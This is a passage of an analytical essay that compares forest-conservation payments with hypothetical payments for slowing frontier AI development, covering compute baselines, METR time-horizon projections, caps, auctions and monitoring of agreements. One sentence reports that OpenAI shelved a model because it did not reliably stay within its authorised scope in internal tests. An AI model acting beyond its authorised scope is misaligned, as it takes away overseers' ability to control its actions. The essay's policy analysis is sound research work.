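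The menu of results and policy contracts has a similar weakness. Chiroleu-Assouline and colleagues assume that the donor has all the bargaining power and can leave countries in the middle of the range with almost no surplus. They argue that donors become more credible when they let a third party such as the World Bank decide on payments. That may help, but third parties face political pressure too. For example, the Green Climate Fund's board had reasons unrelated to emissions to approve Brazil's payment.

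Clawbacks would be harder still to enforce, because a donor can't easily collect money from another state the way a government can from a landowner. In practice, the donor could only deduct the sum from later payments, and a country that owed a lot could leave the scheme. Larger areas and payments for stock are easier to enforce. With larger areas, the donor mainly has to refuse partial enrolment, and with payments for stock, it mainly has to stop paying for lost forest.

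*Addressing Additionality in REDD Contracts When Formal Enforcement Is Absent* (2013) proposes self-enforcing contracts, which both sides keep because they expect to gain more from continuing than from cheating. Suppose that a donor owes Low $150 million for a 30 Mt reduction that Low has already made. If the donor values each tonne at $8, continuing the agreement is worth $90 million a year to it, or $900 million in total at an interest rate of 10%. That is more than it owes, so it has good reason to pay. If it values each tonne at $5.40, continuing is worth only $120 million in total, and it would save money by not paying.

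Self-enforcement therefore works best when conservation is worth much more to the donor than it costs the country. It also limits how much the donor can offer, because a higher price gives the country more reason to keep the agreement but gives the donor less reason to do so.

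## What a counterfactual for frontier AI would measure, and how uncertain it is

A payer that wanted a company or a state to develop frontier AI more slowly would need to measure what the recipient did and estimate what it would have done without the payment, as a forest donor does. (Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.) Such payments are hypothetical, but slowing down has prominent supporters. After several hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while President Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed.

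### What could take the place of emissions

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever forest it comes from. Nothing in AI development has this property, so the payer would have to choose a stand-in for risk. One candidate is compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform. The main options are:

| Measure | How an outsider could check it | Why it can miss changes in risk |
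|---|---|---|
| AI chips operated | Sales records, site visits, electricity use | The same chips can train a new model or serve customers |
| Compute in the largest training run | Company logs, compared with the number of chips | Better algorithms need less of it |
| Spending | Audited accounts | Prices change, and much of the money serves existing customers |
| Capability scores | Independent tests, if the developer gives access | Test tasks may not resemble real or dangerous work |
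| Pretraining loss | Tests on agreed data, with access to the model | It misses gains from later training |
| Public releases | Anyone can count them | Developers also use models they have not released |

Releases are the easiest measure to verify but probably the worst, because a developer paid to release fewer models could keep its best ones for its own research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. The Indian Express reports that METR found three unreleased models, whose training had finished between July and October.

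Compute is the closest equivalent to the forest formula of area times carbon per hectare. For a training run, in which a developer builds a model from data:

compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

If 100,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer trains a model using 40% of that capacity for 90 days, the training run takes about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. An inspector could count the chips, but would need the company's logs to know how much of their capacity went to training and for how long, because the developer might have used them to serve customers for half of those 90 days.

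Capability scores are closer to what a payer worries about, but most tests use tasks that a computer can mark. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks involve no other agents and rarely require a model to use limited resources efficiently, as METR had acknowledged. In November 2026 METR added tasks that call for more judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

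The scores are also imprecise at the frontier, because the best models can solve most of the tasks. METR estimated in early 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Most countries in the World Bank's forest fund have far more precise estimates of their emissions. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure. A scheme would also need its own testing budget, because METR may publish a result long after a model's release, or skip the model (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

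In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a different measure, a model's loss, or log-perplexity. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of data. Loss measures how badly it predicts data it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on this and other measures, and not to cross them until they can monitor AI systems better.

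He also lists the measure's weaknesses. Developers train and test on different data, so their losses are hard to compare. The loss does not correspond to any particular task, and it misses the large gains from teaching a model to reason step by step after pretraining. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that no other laboratory's figures are available, so for now a payer could apply the measure to only one company.

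Compute is probably the best of these measures to base a contract on, because large numbers of chips need buildings and electricity that outsiders can observe. Its main fault is that developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of compute.

### Better algorithms at constant compute

Forest accounts usually hold carbon per hectare constant. The equivalent factor in AI rises as researchers find better training methods:

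effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose, for illustration, that without a payment a developer's compute would grow fourfold a year while efficiency doubled every year. Effective compute would then grow 64-fold in two years, or six doublings. If the developer accepted a payment to hold compute constant, effective compute would still double twice over those two years, but a payer that counted only operations would record no growth. In practice, a freeze might also slow algorithmic research, because researchers need compute for their experiments.

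METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests that this problem is serious. On a capability index that Anthropic compiles from many tests, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic was using more computing power, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. A baseline for compute would have missed most of the speed-up.

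*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who makes a similar point in favour of pretraining loss. The employee is unsure that it is the right measure for pacing development, but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to explain a very large part of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to censor confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. By contrast, anyone could read in the UN's review of Guyana's reference level which errors the experts had found and how much each correction changed the level. A government paying for AI restraint might have to accept a baseline without being able to show the most important evidence to its parliament or to the recipient's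 competitors.

### Why an average of past years fails

The most common method for forests, which sets the reference level at a historical average, doesn't work for a quantity that keeps doubling. Suppose a developer's largest training run doubles every year, from 1 unit of compute in year 1 to 16 units in year 5. The reference level is then the average, 6.2 units. Without a payment, the developer would use 32 units in year 6. If it uses only 20, that is over a third less than it would have used, but it earns nothing because 20 is more than three times the reference level. A shorter reference period doesn't solve the problem, since even using year 5 alone would set the level at only 16.

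The baseline therefore has to be a growth rate. The usual way to estimate one is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of past values, which gives a constant doubling time. As with trend lines for forests, the last years strongly influence the projection. If the line is fitted to five yearly values, a developer that raises the last one by 10% raises the projection for five years later by about 16%. Any error in the growth rate also compounds each year.

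### A two-year projection from METR's data

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, shows how large these errors can be. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on more tasks, with separate doubling times for different starting years.

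If the doubling time is D days, growth over two years is

2^(730 ÷ D)

The longest horizon in the January table was 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Projecting two years ahead from there gives:

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 13-fold | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 48-fold | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 302-fold | 1,611 hours |

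The projected task length is almost two working weeks in the first row and about 40 in the last, so the choice of reference period alone changes the baseline by a factor of 23. For the example forest country, replacing a ten-year average with a five-year one changed the reference level by 16%. If a developer's horizon actually reached 255 hours, the developer would appear to have shown great restraint compared with the last row's projection, but to have sped up compared with the first row's.

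The projection also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's earlier set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 108.9 days, which gives 104-fold growth in two years. Switching to the new tasks, along with changing some of the models and the testing software, almost tripled the projection. METR thinks the new tasks are better but probably drawn from a slightly different range of difficulty. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

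METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. An error of that size in the starting point would be minor here, reducing 70 hours to 56. Later data have barely changed the longer trends. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results, uses data up to April 2026 and gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023. These imply growth of about 15-fold and 50-fold, respectively.

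*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This uncertainty could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it changed the doubling times by less than 10%. An error of that size matters little for judging whether AI is improving quickly, but it matters more to a payer, because making the 88.6-day doubling time 10% longer or shorter changes the two-year projection from 302-fold to 180-fold or 570-fold.

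A doubling of the time horizon may also not always represent the same progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR put the horizon of GPT-4o, released in 2024, at about 6 minutes. The trend since 2024 therefore starts in this easier range, and may exaggerate how fast the horizon will grow from 5 hours onwards.

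### Whether the recent acceleration will last

A payer that fits its baseline to recent years assumes that development has permanently sped up. Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether development had sped up using four measures of capability. On three of them, two lines fitted best, with models that reason step by step improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. The fourth showed no acceleration. Several other curves fitted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

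The trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss has an even sharper break. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to it. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once the loss reaches about 0.70, and reports that a recent model was at 0.76. OpenAI would need another 2.7 years to reach 0.70 at the older rate, but less than five months at the newer rate. If a developer in this position had not reached 0.70 after a year, it would have shown no restraint under a baseline set at the older rate, but would have held back for more than seven months under one set at the newer rate.

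It's hard to say which rate is the better guide. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. The rate could fall again if those investments were a one-time boost, or rise if AI keeps taking over more of the research. The loss also has a floor, because some data are impossible to predict exactly, so the rate must eventually slow even if capability keeps growing. Nobody knows how close the latest models are to that floor.

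Anthropic's pace appears to have doubled, but Infobae reports METR's caveat that growth in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow. Part of the acceleration could therefore be a return to normal, as when forest clearing in Paraguay picked up again after a wet year.

Suppose that a developer's index rose by 10 points a year until 2025 and by 19 points the following year. A baseline that continues the newer rate projects a rise of 38 points over the next two years. If growth then falls back to 10 points a year because a temporary boost has ended, the developer appears to have given up 18 points, even though it didn't slow down on purpose. This is the AI equivalent of tropical hot air. A baseline that continues the older rate has the opposite flaw, because a developer that cuts its growth from 19 points a year to 12 gets no credit.

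### Stated plans as evidence

The payer could instead ask developers what they intend to build. Their plans are informative because a company has to order chips and secure electricity well before a large training run. But plans can change a lot within a year. Reported figures for OpenAI's planned spending on compute through 2030 rose from about $600 billion to $856 billion within 2026. If a payer had used the second figure as a baseline and OpenAI had then returned to its first plan, the company would have appeared to give up about $256 billion of spending.

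Nobody was offering such a payment when OpenAI raised its plans, and nothing suggests that it raised them with one in mind. The example shows that honest plans can change so much that a dishonest revision could easily pass for an honest one. Announcements of data centres have a similar weakness, because a company can announce a site before it has the money to build it, or ask for grid connections in several places when it intends to use only one. Construction under way and chips delivered are better evidence.

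Plans can also be too low. Amodei said in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned its capacity for tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter. Annualising exaggerates the miss. At that rate usage tripled in three months, when the plan had allowed for it to grow by a factor of 1.8, so Anthropic ended the quarter about 70% above its plan. That is still a large error for a company forecasting its own business a few months ahead. But revenue and usage measure demand for existing models, so they are weaker evidence of how fast Anthropic was developing new ones.

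Planned releases are no more reliable as a baseline. OpenAI meant to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Google also dropped a planned model, Gemini 3.5 Pro. A payer using release plans as its baseline would have counted both decisions as restraint, although neither company was paid to make them. OpenAI's decision may well have reduced risk, but it wasn't additional, and the model still existed inside the company.

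Developers' reports on their own progress also need checking. Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount, and estimated the overall acceleration at about twofold. In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. Among other problems, the report relied on a small staff survey.

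Whether a developer gains from exaggerating its progress depends on how the estimate will be used. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring once its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and in August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR later estimated a speedup almost exactly at that threshold, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A developer may prefer to report slow progress under such safety rules, but it would gain from predicting fast progress if it were selling restraint. A payer could compare what the company tells it with what the company tells investors or regulators, and the company would have to explain any difference.

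### The record of independent forecasters

Outside forecasters have less reason to exaggerate, but many have recently been too cautious. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised her forecast in case growth was speeding up.

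Seven weeks later, METR's estimate for the leading model had risen from about 5 hours to 12. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecasts for software engineering looked much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate, for Claude Opus 4.6, was too noisy to prove her range wrong, but her reassessment shows how quickly a well-informed forecaster can lose confidence in a forecast for the same year.

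METR's finding about Anthropic also surprised many specialists. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Some of the error arose because forecasters who saw only public models had incomplete data. Mowshowitz notes that counting Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

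In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks influential forecasts have erred in the other direction. He argues that AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, and extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He finds that the length of tasks agents inside OpenAI could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than these forecasts implied.

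OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives some support to both sides. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. This progress is fast, but agents that fail more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks fall well short of the 12-hour horizon that METR had estimated for a different company's model eight months earlier. The gap is plausibly due to real research being much messier than METR's tasks.

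So a forecaster can underestimate test scores and overestimate performance on real work in the same year. Success rates on real tasks seem closer to what a payer would care about, but they are harder to turn into a baseline. This is because a rate of 46% can double only once before it approaches 100%, and because OpenAI, which would be selling restraint, chooses the tasks and measures the results.

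An independent panel would still be a better source for a baseline than a developer's own plan, because the panel would gain nothing from a high number. But it would have to revise its forecast often. No money depended on Cotra's forecast, which had a range of 15 to 40 hours, yet she lost confidence in it ten months before the year ended.

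## Paying for restraint in AI without rewarding announced plans

If neither developers nor independent forecasters can reliably predict how fast AI would otherwise advance, payers have good reason to avoid schemes that depend on such predictions. Most existing proposals for AI agreements avoid them by offering countries benefits for joining. None appears to pay a country or company for the difference between what it built and what it would otherwise have built.

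### What people have proposed

Early plans for AI agreements included benefit-sharing. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed a joint international research body that would distribute the benefits of its work equitably among member states. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) included a promise to work towards sharing the benefits of safe AI worldwide. Sharing benefits equally or equitably doesn't require anyone to estimate how much AI a member has given up.

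*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three benefits that leading countries could share: resources such as computing power, access to AI systems, and money from AI profits or taxes. It suggests that tying these benefits to compliance with safety rules could encourage countries to cooperate. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, benefits could attract countries that are not at the frontier.

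*Sharing the AI Windfall* comes closest to proposing compensation for forgone development. It suggests that the United States could give competitors specialised defensive AI systems in return for credible commitments to stop certain high-risk work. It also describes an earlier proposal, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which members of a coalition would receive benefits that "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation". Someone would have to decide how large those burdens were, so a member seeking compensation would gain from claiming that regulation had prevented an ambitious AI programme.

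The most detailed limits are in a draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². The 90-day run on 100,000 chips described earlier would use about 310 times as many operations as the ban allows. Countries that joined could receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and those that refused might face sanctions.

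*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly expects countries to join an agreement in order to keep their access to advanced chips. It acknowledges that critics may see the agreement as unfair, as they do the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it allows some countries a dangerous capability and denies it to others. The offer of access is also partly a threat, because countries that don't join lose something they could previously buy.

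The calls to slow down in 2026 focused on coordination. In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Fortune (2026) noted that the letter did not ask any company to slow down immediately. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* went further by proposing that the government require a temporary pause.

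*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking a global agreement. None of these steps is a payment. Elon Musk endorsed the idea but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). If he is right, public releases would be a poor basis for payment, because a company could delay them without slowing its research.

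### How the forest problems could appear in AI

No AI agreement has yet paid for restraint against a baseline, so the comparisons and assessments that follow are inferences from the forest record:

| Forest problem | Possible equivalent in AI |
|---|---|
| Clearing more forest before the reference period ends | Buying more chips before the baseline date |
| Raising the reference level for expected deforestation | Claiming that a country with no frontier programme would have built one |
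| Choosing reference years with heavy clearing | Announcing a larger training run and asking the payer to use that plan |
| Leaving out a source of emissions that is about to grow | Counting only the first stage of training while expanding later stages |
| Moving clearing to another country | Letting a rival buy the chips and hire the researchers |

Buying extra chips before a baseline is set could pay better than clearing extra forest, because the AI baseline would have to grow. Suppose a payer counts a developer's chips on a baseline date, assumes the number would double every year, and each year gives the developer one credit for every chip below the projected number. An extra chip on the baseline date raises the projection by two chips after one year and four after two. Over those two years, the developer earns four extra credits if it keeps using the chip and six if it sells the chip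 right after the baseline date. With five-year reference and crediting periods, an extra tonne of forest emissions in the reference period earns only one credit.

Even if a government is honest, companies that expect restrictions might stock up on chips, much as landowners may have cleared forest early. With those chips, they would also be better prepared to resume development if the agreement ended.

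The claim that a country would have built a frontier programme resembles Guyana's upward adjustment. The government can cite planned power stations, imported chips or a national AI strategy, but a payer can't observe a programme that was never built. Some of these claims would be true, though. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A payer that ignored every country without a frontier programme could therefore shift development to one of them instead of preventing it.

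Exaggerated announcements are the easiest way to raise a baseline. A developer can announce a training run ten times as large as it intends without buying any chips, whereas a forest country that wants a high average needs years in which people actually cleared a lot of forest.

### A cap compared with a stated plan

Suppose that there are two developers, Fast and Slow. Without a payment, Fast's largest training run next year would use 50 units of compute and Slow's would use 20. A payer wants both to use no more than 20 units. It could pay $20 million for each unit by which a developer's run falls short of its stated plan. Or it could pay $600 million to each developer that stays at or below 20 units, without asking about its plans:

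| Announced plans | Cost of paying against plans | Cost of paying for a cap | Real reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast 50, Slow 20 (both true) | $600 million | $1.2 billion | 30 units |
| Fast 50, Slow 50 | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | 30 units |
| Fast 100, Slow 100 | $3.2 billion | $1.2 billion | 30 units |

If both developers are honest, paying against plans costs half as much, because Slow receives nothing for doing what it would have done anyway. But each extra unit that either developer announces costs the payer $20 million. The cap removes the reward for exaggeration and lets the payer know the most it will have to pay.

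It does not remove adverse selection, because Slow still receives $600 million for no reduction. Suppose staying under the cap would cost Fast $500 million in lost profit, but the payer underestimates this and offers only $400 million. Fast refuses, Slow accepts, and the payer spends $400 million without changing anything. Paying per hectare of standing forest has the same fault.

A cap on compute also weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To hold capability constant at that rate, the payer would have to lower the 20-unit cap to about 6.7 units after one year and 2.2 after two. The draft agreement therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, but that restriction is much harder to verify than the number of chips.

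Developers could try to evade the cap by dividing a training run among small, hidden groups of chips. The draft bans unmonitored groups with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Even at full theoretical speed, a group that size would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But the limit wouldn't stop a country from developing a method that needed far less compute.

Developers who expect a fixed-term limit to lapse can also use its final years to prepare for faster development, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Finke recommends a fixed period followed by conditions that a new organisation, set up at the start, would specify. Companies would still have an incentive to satisfy the wording of those conditions rather than their purpose. A payer could hold back part of the money until after the limit ends and release it only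 if development doesn't immediately surge, but a developer expecting large profits might gladly give it up.

### A baseline date in the past

If a payer bases the reference level on a date that has already passed, companies can't raise it by buying more chips. Using records from before the July 2026 letter, for example, would largely exclude chips that companies bought because they expected a slowdown agreement. The past date would also prevent a state from starting a programme just to qualify for payment.

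A reference level based on past compute quickly goes out of date. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a limit equal to last year's compute would require a developer to stop using three quarters of its current chips, which few would do voluntarily. If the payer instead projects growth from the past date, developers can't change the starting point, but they will argue for a high growth rate.

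A past date works better for deciding who is eligible than for calculating each payment. A payer could offer the fixed payment only to developers that had more than a certain number of chips on that date. This would exclude countries with only hypothetical programmes, but it would reward developers that had raced early and give nothing to those that had held back. Developers might also keep buying chips because they expect a later scheme to use a later date.

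### Plans with money behind them

A payer could count only plans that a developer has backed with chip orders, construction contracts or secured electricity. This would eliminate most empty announcements, but a contract proves little if the developer can cancel it cheaply. In the example, each announced unit is worth $20 million, so a developer that can order the chips for a unit and later cancel for $5 million makes $15 million by exaggerating.

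Requiring commitments that developers can't cancel creates a worse problem. Fast might buy unneeded chips to prove that its plan is real, and it would still have them if it left the agreement. The scheme would have turned a false announcement into the AI equivalent of early clearing. A payer could require the developer to return the chips or move them to a monitored data centre, but it would be paying to undo purchases that its own rules had encouraged.

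Today's contracts may be useful evidence for a one-year baseline, but they would also miss much of what a developer could do in the third year, because data centres can be built quickly. Finke cites a fastest planned construction time of 12 months for a one-gigawatt data centre, and one frontier facility that took only about four months to build.

### Forecasters and auctions

A developer could influence an independent panel's forecast by choosing what to disclose, and the panel might rely on public announcements because it had little other information.

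Even if the panel were unbiased, the payments would attract the wrong participants. Suppose the panel can't distinguish Fast from Slow and forecasts 35 units for both, which is right on average. At $20 million a unit, each would earn $300 million for staying at 20 units. Slow accepts and changes nothing, while Fast refuses because it would lose $500 million in profit. The payer spends $300 million for no reduction, even though nobody has lied.

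An auction would favour Slow even more, because it could bid almost nothing to stay under the cap, while Fast needs at least $500 million. The payer could require both to take part, but then they would no longer be competing and either could refuse until it was paid more.

Buying restraint from one company may also achieve little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize but share the risk of a catastrophe. When one laboratory slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the others slow only part of the way, and the risk falls by much less than under a common rule. A payer would do better to pay each leading developer only if all of them stay under the cap. Each would then have a reason to watch the others, but any one of them could block everyone's payment by exceeding the cap.

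### The same benefit for every member

A payer could give every member of an agreement the same benefit and withdraw it from any that broke the rules. This is closest to the existing proposals. Because the benefit would not depend on announced plans, members could not increase it by exaggerating them. If the benefit were access to a service, such as a monitored AI model, the payer could easily suspend it.

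Countries could join for the benefit without giving anything up. That may be acceptable if the benefit is cheap to provide and the aim is to stop development from moving to new countries. It would be a poor way to compensate a leading developer, because a benefit large enough to persuade that developer would be far too generous to most members. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that persuading China to stop its most advanced work might require the United States to share power as well, for example by giving China some control over how the United States develops and uses its most advanced systems.

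The benefit could also undermine the limit, because countries might use shared chips to train models, or learn from shared models how to improve their own. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit-sharing could spread dangerous capabilities, intensify competition and let powerful states coerce weaker ones. Money, medical technology or closely monitored access would be safer than unrestricted computing power, although a recipient could spend the money on chips.

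Of these designs, a fixed payment for verified compliance seems best for leading developers. A past date would determine who is eligible, and the payment would be made only if they all comply. A modest common benefit suits other countries. Both designs still overpay some recipients, but recipients can't increase the payment by announcing a larger plan.

### Where the comparison with forests breaks down

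A forest donor can sign agreements with dozens of countries, and some of its errors will cancel out. A payer for AI restraint might deal with two governments and three or four companies, so one bad agreement could account for most of the money. A single violation could also defeat the purpose, because a pause by one AI developer may only let another take the lead. By contrast, if one country cuts its forest emissions by 20 Mt, the atmosphere benefits whatever its neighbours do.

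Paying only the leader might increase the danger. In one of Gan's scenarios, some rules that slow a leading country lower the risk of a catastrophe caused by its own AI but raise the risk worldwide, because a rival catches up when AI is already very capable.

Fast growth also makes long contracts risky. In the same model, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had just stopped. Two years into a pause, it would need only 5.7 months because both sides would have kept adding compute, so the leader would have less time to respond if it discovered cheating. Under the main example's assumptions, a voluntary agreement lasts about 19 months before the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real countries, but they suggest that the five-year crediting period common in forest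 schemes could be much too long.

Another difference is that outsiders can observe cleared land and large numbers of chips, but a new algorithm may exist only in a company's files and its researchers' heads. Inspectors would need access to information that companies consider commercially sensitive and governments consider a security risk to share.

Private ownership complicates the choice of whom to pay. If the payer gives the money to a government, the company's investors may still bear the loss. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that investors have already committed capital expecting rapid progress, so they will not let the companies slow down. If the payer gives the money to the company, the government may reject a slower national programme, or a new company may take the paid company's place.

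The main problem is that a unit of AI restraint, unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, has no fixed value. The danger from another unit of compute depends on how capable the models already are and how well people can control them. In Gan's model, three quarters of the risk arises in the last three months of an 18-month period of rapid development. Delay reduces the risk because safety research continues in the meantime. Without that research, slower development could just prolong people's exposure to dangerous models. A payer might therefore need to require safety work as well as less compute, even though safety work is harder to measure.

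### The case against paying, and the reply

Payments could reward the companies that did most to create the danger. A developer that had raced ahead could demand the largest sum because it would have the most to give up, while one that had chosen not to build frontier models would have little to offer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic, the company proposing to pace AI, was also winning the race. Paying Anthropic to slow down would give it money on top of its lead, which it would keep if its rivals had to slow down too.

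Payments could also encourage threats. A government might build a large data centre to make its threat to enter the AI race believable, much as the forest owner in Harstad's model builds a road. After being paid to stop, it could threaten to start again when the contract expired.

Paying AI companies to slow down could cost an enormous amount. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertised a potential market of $30 trillion before selling shares to the public. Even 1% of that would be $300 billion, or 600 times the Green Climate Fund's $500 million forest pilot. A potential market is far larger than the profit a company would lose by slowing down, and a company selling shares has reason to make it sound large. But the company could cite the same figure when negotiating compensation.

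Governments don't need to buy restraint from companies they can regulate. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already, with little preparation, require American developers to slow down. A legal limit would apply to all of them at once and, unlike a payment, would give none a reason to exaggerate its plans. The case for paying therefore applies mainly to foreign governments.

An international limit on AI may attract no one if it doesn't pay participants. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a global pause, argues that countries and companies can't be expected to give up a competitive advantage unless others do too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem among American laboratories. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, after Amodei's proposal President Trump rejected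 a slowdown and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the idea a "Cold War playbook".

These reactions show that agreement would be difficult, but they aren't evidence that money would solve the problem. Trump's stated reason was that "whoever wins AI wins", and a government that believes this would probably care more about assurance that its rival had stopped than about compensation. Gan finds that both countries can gain from a mutual pause without either paying the other, as long as monitoring is cheap enough. In the main example, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement from about 19 months to 32, while doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the start.

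A payer could therefore fund inspectors, chip tracking and secure ways to verify how companies use their data centres. A recipient might still overcharge for an inspection, but an auditor can check what the inspection cost without guessing what the recipient would otherwise have built.
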